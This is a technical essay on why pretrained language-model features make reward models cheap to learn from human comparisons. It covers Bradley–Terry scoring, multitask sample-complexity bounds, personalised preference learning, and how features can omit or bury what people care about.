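# When pretrained representations make human preferences cheap to learn

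## Learning preferences from comparisons, and what makes it cheap

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an output, usually text, a single score meant to track how much people would like it. Developers use reward models to train language models and filter their outputs when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with a clear explanation or an engaging story. The training data are comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) assumes that each label takes five minutes. At that rate, one person labelling forty hours a week would produce about 25,000 in a year. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, uses far more data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues trained their models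 on 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) before any preference learning.

Yet a few thousand comparisons can be enough. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, added one linear layer that outputs a score, and trained the whole model on 6,766 comparisons. The resulting reward model averaged 91.5% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse output, so guessing would score about 50%.

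The Llama model already had much of that ability. When prompted to act as a judge, with no new training, it scored 84.0%. Training on the comparisons added almost nothing on ordinary chat (97.2% before, 97.5% after), but raised the score on mathematics and code from 86.0% to 97.9%. The before and after scores are not strictly comparable, since a prompted judge writes out a verdict and a reward model computes a number. Meta had also already tuned the model to follow instructions, partly with its own preference data, so the new comparisons were not the only preference data behind the result. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that the tuned model was a better starting point than the untuned Llama-3.1-70B.

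A network with random starting weights would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and the difference between a sound program and a broken one from those same 6,766 labels. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) treats a pretrained language model as a requirement for any reward model. For a controlled comparison, we have to look at a video game. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues pretrained a game-playing agent on 9,875 hours of human play, then trained reward models to rank its attempts at reaching a particular launch pad. One version took the agent's internal representation of each moment as input, and the other took a random projection of what was on the screen. The version with pretrained features was more accurate at every number of comparisons, and it passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. This was an easy case, though, because a fixed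 rule supplied the labels, so they contained no human error, and the rule was about navigation, which is much of what the agent had learned from human players.

### From features to a score

A language model turns a prompt and an output into a long vector of numbers, from which it normally predicts the next token. That vector is the representation, and the quantities it encodes are the features. To make a reward model, developers replace the part that predicts tokens with a head, usually a single linear layer, that produces one number:

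r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, φ(x, y) the representation vector and w a list of weights, one for each entry of that vector. The base model is the pretrained model that supplies φ. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put a special marker at the end of each sample and took the score from the vector at that marker, where the model has processed the entire conversation.

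Training can then either keep φ frozen and learn only w, or fine-tune the whole model. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the feature vector has 4,096 entries, so training on frozen features means learning about 4,096 weights, while fine-tuning also adjusts all eight billion parameters. With frozen features, the head can only reweight what the features already contain. Fine-tuning can build new features, but it can also overfit a small dataset. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started their reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 and stopped after one pass through the comparisons, because further passes quickly worsened its predictions on new data.

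Most working reward models are fine-tuned, which makes it harder to credit their success to features inherited from pretraining. The pretrained features φ may already have contained the preference, or pretraining may have left the network in a state where a little more training could build the missing part.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Scores have to be connected to labels somehow, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

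P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 people in 100 would choose A.

Training minimises the logistic loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. The loss on this pair is −log 0.77, or about 0.26, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.23, or about 1.46, if the annotator chose B. A model that gave both outputs the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the score difference is proportional to 0.23 when the label agrees with the prediction and to 0.77 when it does not, so unexpected labels produce larger corrections.

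With a linear head, the score difference equals w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), so learning a preference on frozen features is ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. Any feature that has the same value for both outputs cancels out. If both outputs in every pair are equally polite, the data can't determine the weight on politeness, however many pairs there are.

The reward model's scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A high score therefore means only that an output is predicted to beat lower-scoring outputs for the same prompt, not that it is good. A single label also gives little information about trade-offs. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The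 label does not show how much brevity the rater would give up for a given gain in caution, so the reward model has to infer that from many other pairs.

### Sample complexity and the ceiling on accuracy

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples, here comparisons, that a method needs to bring its error below a chosen level with high probability. Theorists usually measure error as excess loss, the gap between the learned model's loss and that of the best possible predictor. Experimenters more often train on increasingly large subsets of the data and plot accuracy on held-out comparisons, which gives a learning curve.

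Excess loss is measured relative to the best possible predictor, which still makes mistakes. Suppose 77% of people really do prefer A in the pair above. A model with exactly the right scores will predict A and disagree with 23% of annotators. Its average loss on such pairs is about 0.54, and more data won't lower it. Over a whole test set, the highest attainable accuracy is the majority's share averaged across pairs.

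Human preference labels can be inconsistent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs in their dataset and measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart, and dropped a further 22% of samples because their average judgement was near a tie. Agreement rose to 0.878. This filtering gives a clearer training signal, but it also removes the hardest cases from the held-out set, so accuracy figures from differently filtered datasets are hard to compare.

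Voting also raises the highest agreement a model can reach with the labels. If each annotator independently picks the better output three times in four, a perfect model will match a single annotator 75% of the time and the majority of three annotators 84% of the time. But voting only helps where the errors are independent mistakes caused by tiredness, haste or unclear instructions. When people want different things, the majority label hides their disagreement, and a model with one score per output cannot fit both groups' preferences.

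### Three meanings of "cheap"

The claim that preferences are easy to learn can mean that a small number of comparisons is enough to predict held-out labels for the same kinds of prompt and output as the training data. This version of the claim is the easiest to support. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on subsets of MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tested against the aggregated verdict. After two passes through roughly 580 usable comparisons, the reward model agreed with that verdict on 71.8% of test pairs. With ten times as many comparisons, agreement rose to 74.2%.

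A stricter measure is how many comparisons a model needs to predict preferences over unfamiliar outputs. The same researchers also scored their models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, in which most items offer four outputs and guessing scores about 25%. In runs with three passes through the data, the score rose from 33.2% with the smallest subset to 52.6% with the full set, while held-out accuracy stayed almost the same (71.0% and 70.9%). Overfitting explains some of this, since two passes gave better held-out results than three. Still, someone tracking only held-out accuracy would have stopped collecting labels at 580 and missed most of the improvement on *RewardBench 2*.

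A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how unfamiliar the outputs are. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that the original RewardBench no longer separates strong reward models and that it contains clues to the right answers, such as a particular way of formatting correct solutions to mathematics problems. They retrained a reward model on the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, using a newer Llama of the same size, and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies length and formatting separately from correctness. The model scored 77.3% overall, but its accuracy was 91.0% when the better output was longer or more elaborately formatted and 64.5% when the worse output was.

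The most demanding sense of "cheap" requires the learned reward model to work well when it is used to steer a policy, the model that generates the outputs. Steering favors the outputs that score highest. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. If a reward model is sound except that it gives a very high score to one bad output in every hundred, a random pair includes such an output about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers accuracy on a comparison test by at most two points. But best-of-N selection picks one of these bad outputs on 15% of prompts when N = 16 and on 63% when N = 100.

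Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy towards higher scores, applies the same pressure. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, partly, as Zhao explains, to keep the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

A reward model's accuracy on a test set can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same initial policy against each of three reward models and scored the results on Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to 500 difficult prompts. Before this training, the policy scored 62.4.

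| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Policy's Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Trained on English comparisons | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Older baseline | 70.7% | 80.7 |

The most accurate reward model produced the weakest policy, and two other tests gave the same order. But this comparison covers only three reward models, and the judge may have its own biases. Length noticeably affected the English reward model's rankings. It ranked a concise right answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a wordy wrong one only 59.8%. If the judge also favors long answers, part of the 87.0 comes from that shared bias.

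The number of pairs can understate how much annotation a method uses. Kaufmann and colleagues matched their standard reward model's score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs by also using how strongly the annotators agreed. But this relied on four people's judgements of each pair, whereas the standard method used a single label.

### The question and its two roots

Pretraining clearly reduces the number of comparisons needed. It is less clear how much of the reduction comes from the pretrained features rather than from earlier rounds of preference tuning, easy test items or the flexibility of fine-tuning, and what happens when the features don't suit the preference being learned. The features may lack something people care about or introduce an unwanted bias. *RewardBench 2* includes evidence that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

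The idea of reusing features is older than language models. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, trace it to work on multitask learning by Caruana in 1997, Thrun and Pratt in 1998 and Baxter in 2000. If many tasks share a representation, it can be learned from all of them together, and a new task then needs only enough data to fit a small predictor on top. Learning rewards from comparisons took its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments using human choices between short clips of behaviour. Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They got good results on the style of a text with 5,000 comparisons. For summaries they used 60,000, and the models learned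 to copy whole sentences from the source, which labellers rated highly, perhaps because the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. One can treat a preference as the new task and pretraining as the source of the shared representation, but the match is loose because the multitask results assume earlier tasks that resemble the new one, and a language model's main earlier task was predicting the next token.

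## What the theory promises when many preferences share features

The mathematics is simplest when the features are already known and only the head is left to learn. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case. They assumed that a person's true reward is a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights w*, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They then fitted weights ŵ to n comparisons by minimising the logistic loss. If the compared pairs vary along every feature direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

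‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a fixed constant, Σ describes which pairs people compared, and γ depends on how large the scores can get. Leaving those aside, the error scales as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a feature vector twice as long needs about twice as many for the same error.

The constant γ can matter as much as d. It is about 0.2 if no score exceeds 1 in size, but about 0.007 if scores can reach 5, which raises the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee almost 900-fold. More comparisons are needed because someone who likes A far better than B picks A nearly every time, so the labels show which output is better but hardly how much better. The bound is calculated as if every pair could be this lopsided, so it overstates the number of comparisons needed for most real datasets.

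### Why the choice of pairs matters

The subscript Σ changes what the bound means. Write Δ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in a pair. Then Σ is the covariance of those differences, the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n pairs, and the squared error on the left of the bound works out as

‖ŵ − w*‖²_Σ = average over the compared pairs of ((ŵ − w*) · Δ)².

The bound limits the average squared error in the predicted score difference, measured on the pairs that people compared. It guarantees accurate predictions on similar pairs, but not accurate weights.

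Suppose the two features are clarity and humour, and the outputs in a typical pair differ by 1 in clarity but only by 0.1 in humour. If the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1, the weight on clarity can be off by at most 0.1, but the weight on humour can be off by 1. Learning the humour weight to the same accuracy would take a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind, or far fewer pairs that differ substantially in humour. If a policy learns to tell jokes, the reward model will score its outputs inaccurately, even though the model's error on the original pairs is small.

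Zhu and colleagues proved that this can produce a poor policy. They constructed a problem with four possible outputs in which always choosing the output with the highest fitted score gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons (beyond one) went into the fit. An output that people rarely compared can get an inflated score by chance, and the policy then chooses it. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to judge each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n), multiplied by a coverage coefficient that is large when the comparisons provide little information about the outputs a good policy would choose. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

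In the extreme case where every output has a feature of its own, what is learned about one output carries over to another only through chains of comparisons, so the scores are comparable only if the comparisons link all the outputs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) extends this connectivity requirement to general reward models. It shows that, for any margin s, the share of pairs the learned model orders correctly is at least the fraction whose true scores differ by s or more, minus a term proportional to 1/(s²λ), where λ measures connectivity. Halving λ doubles that term, and halving s quadruples it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also uses margin and connectivity to study how accuracy changes when one output in each pair is the best of several samples.

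### Learning the features from other tasks

The analysis so far takes the features as given. Multitask theory also accounts for the data needed to learn them, assuming that many tasks share the same features and differ only in their heads. For preferences, a task could be one person's taste.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes that tasks are drawn at random from an "environment" of related problems, such as recognising different handwritten characters. A neural network with W weights computes k features, and each task adds its own small head. For a fixed accuracy and ignoring constants, t tasks trained together need about k + W/t examples each, because examples from every task help fit the W shared weights. With k = 10 and a million weights, that is about 1,010 examples per task for a thousand tasks and 11 for a million tasks. A new task from the same environment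 then needs only about k examples. However, the guarantee for new tasks requires the number of training tasks, and not just the number of examples, to be of order W, which is about a million tasks in this example.

That requirement comes from treating the tasks as random draws. A learner can know each training task perfectly and still have seen too few to know what the environment contains. Du and colleagues replaced the random draws with direct conditions on how the tasks cover the features, and this let every example count, whichever task it came from. For linear features, d inputs and k shared features, their bound on the average excess loss for a new task is proportional to

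dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂,

where T is the number of training tasks, n₁ the number of examples in each, and n₂ the number of examples of the new task. Learning the new task alone gives d/n₂. Take d = 4,096 and k = 10, and ignore constants, logarithms and the noise level. Reaching 0.1 alone takes about 41,000 examples. With shared features, 200 examples of the new task are enough, but only after the training tasks have supplied about 819,000 between them. The total amount of labelling has gone up. The saving goes to whoever comes next, so it pays off only when there are many newcomers or when the earlier data were cheap.

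Du and colleagues worked with squared loss, whereas reward models use logistic loss. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a version that covers both. Let H be the set of representations the learner can choose from and F the set of heads. With t training tasks, n examples of each and m examples of the new task, the excess loss on the new task is at most of order

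(1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F)/m),

up to logarithms. The number ν measures task diversity. C measures how flexible a set of functions is. Tripuraneni and colleagues define it through Gaussian complexity: assign random noise to the inputs, find the function in the set that best matches the noise, and average the quality of that match over many draws. A flexible set can match almost any noise, so it needs more data before a good fit means anything. For many common models C is roughly the number of free parameters. A linear head on k features has C(F) of about k.

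The total number of training examples therefore has to grow with C(H) + t·C(F), where C(H) is for the shared representation and C(F) is for each of the t heads. Once the representation is learned, a new task needs only C(F) examples, while learning it alone would take about C(H) + C(F).

1. The learner fits one representation and t heads together, choosing the combination with the lowest average loss on the training data. The true combination is one of the candidates, so the winner fits the training data at least as well as the truth does.
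2. With enough data, training loss is close to expected loss for all candidates at once, so the winner must also be nearly optimal on fresh examples of the training tasks. The gap depends on the complexity of the whole combination. A "chain rule" splits this into a part for the representation, which shrinks with all nt examples, and a part for the heads, which shrinks only with the n examples of each task.
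3. Task diversity turns a small average error on the training tasks into a small error on the worst possible new task. This is where the division by ν comes in.
4. The learner freezes the representation and fits a new head to m examples. The final error is the loss caused by the imperfect representation plus the ordinary error of fitting a small head.

In this procedure, the learner infers the features only from the labels of the training tasks, because no one labels the features directly. The tasks therefore have to differ from one another.

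### Why the training tasks must be diverse

If the true features of an answer are its accuracy and its warmth, but a thousand people all compare answers by accuracy alone, the joint fit will find accuracy. It also has room for a second feature, but none of the comparisons depend on what that feature is, so warmth and the number of commas would both fit the data perfectly.

A new person values accuracy and warmth equally. Given two equally accurate answers, one of them warmer by 2 units, she prefers the warmer one with probability σ(2), or about 88%, under the Bradley–Terry model. If the learned representation holds only accuracy and commas, and commas are unrelated to warmth, the best head predicts 50%. More comparisons from her won't help as long as the representation stays frozen. A model trained from scratch would serve her better because it would eventually learn to represent warmth.

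The same failure occurs if everyone cares about warmth but weighs it in the same proportion to accuracy. The learner can then infer only a weighted sum of the two features from the labels, and can't separate them for someone who wants a different mix.

For linear heads, Tripuraneni and colleagues measure diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ over the training tasks, where a is a task's weight vector. If half the people have weights (1, 1) and the other half (1, −1), this eigenvalue is 1. If the weights are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), it drops to 0.01. The part of the bound that covers the representation then becomes a hundred times larger, so the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many training comparisons. The bound therefore still guarantees that a feature everyone cares about slightly can be learned, but only with a very large number of comparisons.

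Diversity also requires at least k tasks, since fewer than k heads can't cover k directions. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no classification with shared linear features, a learner with k tasks or fewer needs as much data as it would if it learned each task separately. When the number of tasks t exceeds k, the requirement falls to about dk/t + k examples per task at a fixed accuracy, which is tight up to constant factors.

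Even when the training tasks are diverse, some new tasks are harder to learn than others. The bound of Du and colleagues given above is an average over new tasks spread evenly across all directions. For one specified task, the bound can be up to k times larger. If each task is one person's preferences, a person with unusual tastes may benefit much less from the shared features than the average suggests.

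Zhu and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume realizability in their bounds, which means that the true preference can be written exactly in terms of the available features. Baxter's main theorems and the dk/t + k result of Aliakbarpour and colleagues don't need this assumption, but they guarantee only an error close to the best that the candidate representations and heads allow. If none of those can express the preference, some error remains no matter how many comparisons people supply.

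### From tasks to people

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, applied this theory to preferences. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process of training a policy against a reward learned from people. Their model starts with a d-dimensional feature vector φ from a pretrained language model. A shared function ψ compresses it to k features, with k much smaller than d, and each person i has a private weight vector θᵢ:

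rᵢ = θᵢ · ψ(φ).

N people each provide N_p comparisons, and the learner fits ψ and all the weight vectors together. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Realizability: some ψ in the chosen family, with suitable weights, reproduces every person's true reward.
- Diversity: the N weight vectors spread evenly over all k directions.
- Uniqueness: two versions of ψ that make nearly the same predictions for a diverse group are nearly the same function, apart from a rotation.
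- Concentration: the feature differences in the sample have nearly the same covariance as those in the whole population of pairs.

Only the last condition depends mainly on collecting enough data. Realizability and diversity are claims about people, and a better algorithm can't make them true.

Under these assumptions, Park and colleagues bound how far each person's learned policy falls short of a target policy, such as the best one for that person. The bound is a coverage coefficient multiplied by the square root of

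k · (complexity of the joint model)/(N·N_p) + k/N_p,

again leaving out constants and logarithms. The part with N·N_p pays for the shared features, using everybody's comparisons, and k/N_p pays for the person's own weights. For a new person, the learner freezes ψ and fits only a new weight vector. The bound has the same form, and any error in ψ carries over to the newcomer. Park and colleagues also adapted the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues to show that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order √(k/N_p) in every case.

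### A worked case: 4,096 features and 1,000 people

If ψ is linear, it has dk parameters, and each of the N people adds k more. Park and colleagues compare this total with the Nd parameters needed to learn everyone separately. With d = 4,096 (the length of the feature vector in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), k = 10 and N = 1,000 people, the shared model has about 51,000 parameters, or 51 per person. Separate models need 4,096 per person, about 80 times as many.

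The guarantee improves by much less. Their theorem multiplies the complexity of the joint model by another factor of k, so the quantity that sets the number of comparisons per person is

k · (dk + Nk)/N = k²(1 + d/N).

For separate models, the corresponding quantity is d. These numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a labelling budget.

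| Shared features (k) | People (N) | Parameters per person, k(1 + d/N) | Guaranteed rate, k²(1 + d/N) | Rate for separate models, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 420 | 4,196 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 51 | 510 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 163 | 5,218 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 10,000 | 45 | 1,443 | 4,096 |

With 1,000 people and 10 shared features, the guarantee is about eight times better than for separate learning. This advantage disappears at around 28 shared features, and with 32 the guarantee is slightly worse, even though the shared model still has 25 times fewer parameters. With only 100 people, there is no guaranteed gain even with 10 shared features.

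Sharing 32 features among 1,000 people could still be useful, because the upper bound is only the number of comparisons that one proof shows to be enough, and fewer might also be enough. At k = 32 the lower bound corresponds to a rate of 32 and the upper bound to 5,218, and the true rate could be anywhere between them. Park and colleagues point out this gap, which is a factor of √k in the error and so a factor of k in the number of comparisons. They add that earlier multitask results have the same gap. For example, the bound that Tripuraneni and colleagues derive for logistic regression has dk² where counting parameters would suggest dk.

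The extra factor probably comes from the proofs. For classification, Aliakbarpour and colleagues have a tight result of dk/t + k per task. With 1,000 tasks and 32 features, that is 163, which matches the parameter count in the table. For linear regression, *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) shows that a rescaled ("whitened") version of ordinary least squares reaches the known lower bounds for estimating shared features when the inputs are well behaved, so earlier upper bounds were too loose. Neither result covers Bradley–Terry comparisons, so the 25-fold saving remains a plausible guess for preferences.

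The bound may be pessimistic in another way. As N grows with N_p fixed, k²(1 + d/N) approaches k², not zero. Taken literally, this means that more people can't make up for too few comparisons from each. But Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that, given enough tasks, k + 2 examples per task can be enough to learn a good linear representation, even though that is too few to find an accurate head for any single task. The algorithm checks only whether some head on a candidate representation fits all of a task's examples, and it selects a representation for which this rarely fails.

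This result doesn't carry over easily to people. It assumes that the right head makes no mistakes on any task, but human labels are noisy. For d = 4,096, k = 10 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee also requires around 10²² tasks, ignoring constants, which is far more than there are people. This is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be much smaller, but the bound isn't a useful guide to how large a dataset should be.

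The theorems assume that the learner finds the best joint fit of features and heads. Finding that fit is a separate computational problem that involves factorising a matrix, which ordinary convex optimisation doesn't cover. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) offers an efficient method for linear features, but says it is largely an open question when such problems can be solved in general.

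A simulation in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of diversity. The paper argues that diversity among users is both necessary and sufficient for efficient personalised learning. With 10 simulated users whose tastes covered all the relevant directions, a simple algorithm that acted on its current best estimates made poor choices only in an initial phase, while it was still identifying each user's preferences. In tests with 10, 50 and 100 users, the average loss from choosing the top-scored option fell exponentially as the amount of data collected in advance grew. That is much faster than √(k/n), because an error in the scores does no harm once it is too small to change which option comes first. But the simulated users had rewards of exactly the assumed form, so the experiment does not test realizability.

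### How well does language-model pretraining fit?

Park and colleagues' model takes the 4,096 features from pretraining as given. The separate models in the comparison use the same features, so the eightfold improvement at k = 10 comes from pooling data across people and is additional to any gain from pretraining. To explain what pretraining itself contributes, we have to apply the theory with text prediction as the training tasks.

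Each word in the vocabulary can be treated as a task, because a language model's last layer has a weight vector for every possible next word, much as the multitask models have a head for every task. Du and colleagues remark that their results also apply to a single problem with many classes, provided the classes are diverse. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) develops this idea for models that learn by filling in missing words. It measures diversity by the smallest singular value of the last layer, ν̃. When ν̃ is large, the error on a later task shrinks as 1/(ν̃√n), where n is the number of pretraining examples, compared with 1/√m for ordinary learning from m labelled examples. Since n is typically far larger than m, the gain could be substantial.

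This removes one of the doubts about the analogy, since a vocabulary has far more "tasks" than any preference dataset has annotators. It remains unclear whether the features that separate one next word from another are the features people care about. A vocabulary can be diverse in every direction that matters for prediction and still leave out the difference between a tactful answer and a patronising one. In the two-feature example, the representation would be sure to keep warmth only if warmth helped to predict text.

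Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, identified a condition under which prediction does help. They argued that many text classification tasks can be recast as completing a sentence. To judge an answer, for example, one could append "Overall, this answer is" and compare the probabilities of "helpful" and "useless". If a task has this form and the language model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, a linear head on the model's features solves the task with error at most on the order of √ε, so dividing ε by four halves the bound.

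Some preferences fit this condition well. People often write about whether a proof is right or a recipe works, so a good text predictor has to represent these things. One person's private taste is a harder case, because a model can't tell from an answer's text who will read it, and no continuation is especially likely. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect that a model can learn widely shared standards of quality from little data than that it can learn individual quirks this way. Even for shared standards, applying the theory to comparisons between two outputs is an extrapolation, because Saunshi and colleagues proved their result for classifying texts.

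The new task's inputs may also differ from the training inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. Du and colleagues relax this for linear features, requiring only that the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. If the training inputs vary a hundredth as much in some direction, measured by variance, the guarantee requires about a hundred times as much training data. Pretraining covers a wide range of human writing, but reward models mostly score text written by other language models, whose distinctive patterns may be rare in human writing.

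The number of features poses another difficulty. In the multitask bounds, the reduction in data comes from compressing d inputs into k features, but a language model's feature vector is long, and generally longer in larger models. A rate of √(d/n) would then imply that larger base models need more comparisons, and that a few hundred comparisons could hardly train a head with 4,096 weights. Yet Kaufmann and colleagues trained a fairly accurate reward model on only about 580 comparisons, and they fine-tuned all eight billion parameters.

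The likely explanation is that the effective dimension matters more than d. The effective dimension is the number of feature directions that both affect the preference and vary enough in the data to be learned. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that their logistic bound depends on the variance of the data in each direction, which can give a much smaller figure than d or k if the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses lie on a low-dimensional surface.

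Du and colleagues also analyse a representation that rescales the features without compressing them, giving large values to those that were useful in earlier tasks. When the learner then fits a head with a penalty on large weights, features with large values need only small weights to influence the score, so the penalty favours them over features with small values. A representation can therefore have thousands of features and still steer the learner towards a few of them. This seems a better description of a pretrained language model than compression to 10 features. It also shows how inherited features can mislead, since a feature that was prominent in pretraining will be easy to use whether or not it is related to what people want.

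Most of these theorems assume a fixed representation, while most reward models fine-tune it. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they hold the features fixed for simplicity, although the reward models they have in mind train them further. Tripuraneni and colleagues list fine-tuning as a direction for future work. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) moves towards fine-tuning by letting people share a small, structured change to the model's weights. In its analysis, sharing works well when people's preferences are similar, because a few directions are enough to describe them, but the same similarity leaves the remaining directions poorly determined.

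Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that earlier theory could not explain why larger pretrained models need fewer examples of a new task. They propose a framework called caulking, modelled on methods that adapt a pretrained model by training a small part of it or a small addition to it. Within that framework, they prove that a better pretrained model lowers the number of examples needed. The result is for downstream tasks in general, so applying it to human comparisons requires assuming that a small adjustment is enough to turn the pretrained model into a good judge of what people prefer.

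## When features omit a preference, bury it or tie it to something else

Most of the bounds above assume that some head on the features reproduces the true preference. That assumption fails under omission, when the features lack something people care about. Two other problems can arise even when the assumption holds. In burial, a feature is present but varies so little that the learner barely uses it. In entanglement, a feature rises and falls with another, so either one could explain the labels.

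### Omission

Suppose a representation records an answer's fluency and length, but not whether its cited sources exist. If two answers match in fluency and length but one cites invented sources, their feature vectors are identical. Then w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)) is zero for every w, and every head predicts 50%. If 90% of people prefer the answer with real sources, the head's average loss on such pairs is 0.693. The best possible predictor has a loss of 0.325, only because people disagree. Training on more comparisons doesn't reduce the excess of 0.368. If a fifth of all pairs are like this, the head's accuracy on the whole dataset is at least eight percentage points below the best attainable.

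In real data, a quality that the features omit usually correlates with something they include. If answers with real sources also tend to be longer, training will raise the weight on length as the best available substitute. This improves test accuracy, but it also makes the reward model give longer answers higher scores.

Omission should be rare, even though a few thousand numbers have to stand for a whole conversation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost never map two different texts to the same final vector. The weight settings that would cause such a collision form a set of measure zero, and the probability of landing in that set is zero, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of gradient steps. They also found no collisions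 in billions of tests on six language models. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding the weights can break the guarantee.

The vector therefore almost always differs between two texts, but a linear head may still be unable to use the difference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. Suppose half the prompts ask for summaries, where 80% of people choose the shorter output, and half ask for stories, where 80% choose the longer one. A head that sees only length and task type gets 50%. Task type is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when their scores are compared, and summaries and stories push the length weight equally in opposite directions. Adding one more feature, length multiplied by a task indicator of +1 or −1, would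 bring accuracy to 80%. For a linear head, a preference is omitted when no direction in the feature space tracks it, even if a more flexible head could work it out from the same vector.

### Burial

When features are uncorrelated and labels are close to evenly split, a feature's weight estimated from n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√(nv), where v is the variance of the feature's differences across pairs. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if v is 1 and 40,000 if v is 0.01, as it is for humour in the earlier example.

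That hundredfold increase in data is needed to estimate the weight equally precisely, but that precision doesn't always matter. If the feature were multiplied by ten, its variance would rise from 0.01 to 1, but logistic regression without a penalty would divide its weight by ten and make exactly the same predictions. Burying a feature therefore doesn't harm an unpenalised head that scores outputs like those in its training pairs, but it does when new outputs vary more in that feature than the old ones did, as when a policy learns to tell jokes.

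It also does harm when the learner needs a penalty, as it nearly always does with a language model's features. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred comparisons, many heads will fit every label, and training without a penalty would push the weights towards infinity. Penalising large weights or stopping early selects one solution and, as in the analysis by Du and colleagues, favours features that vary a lot.

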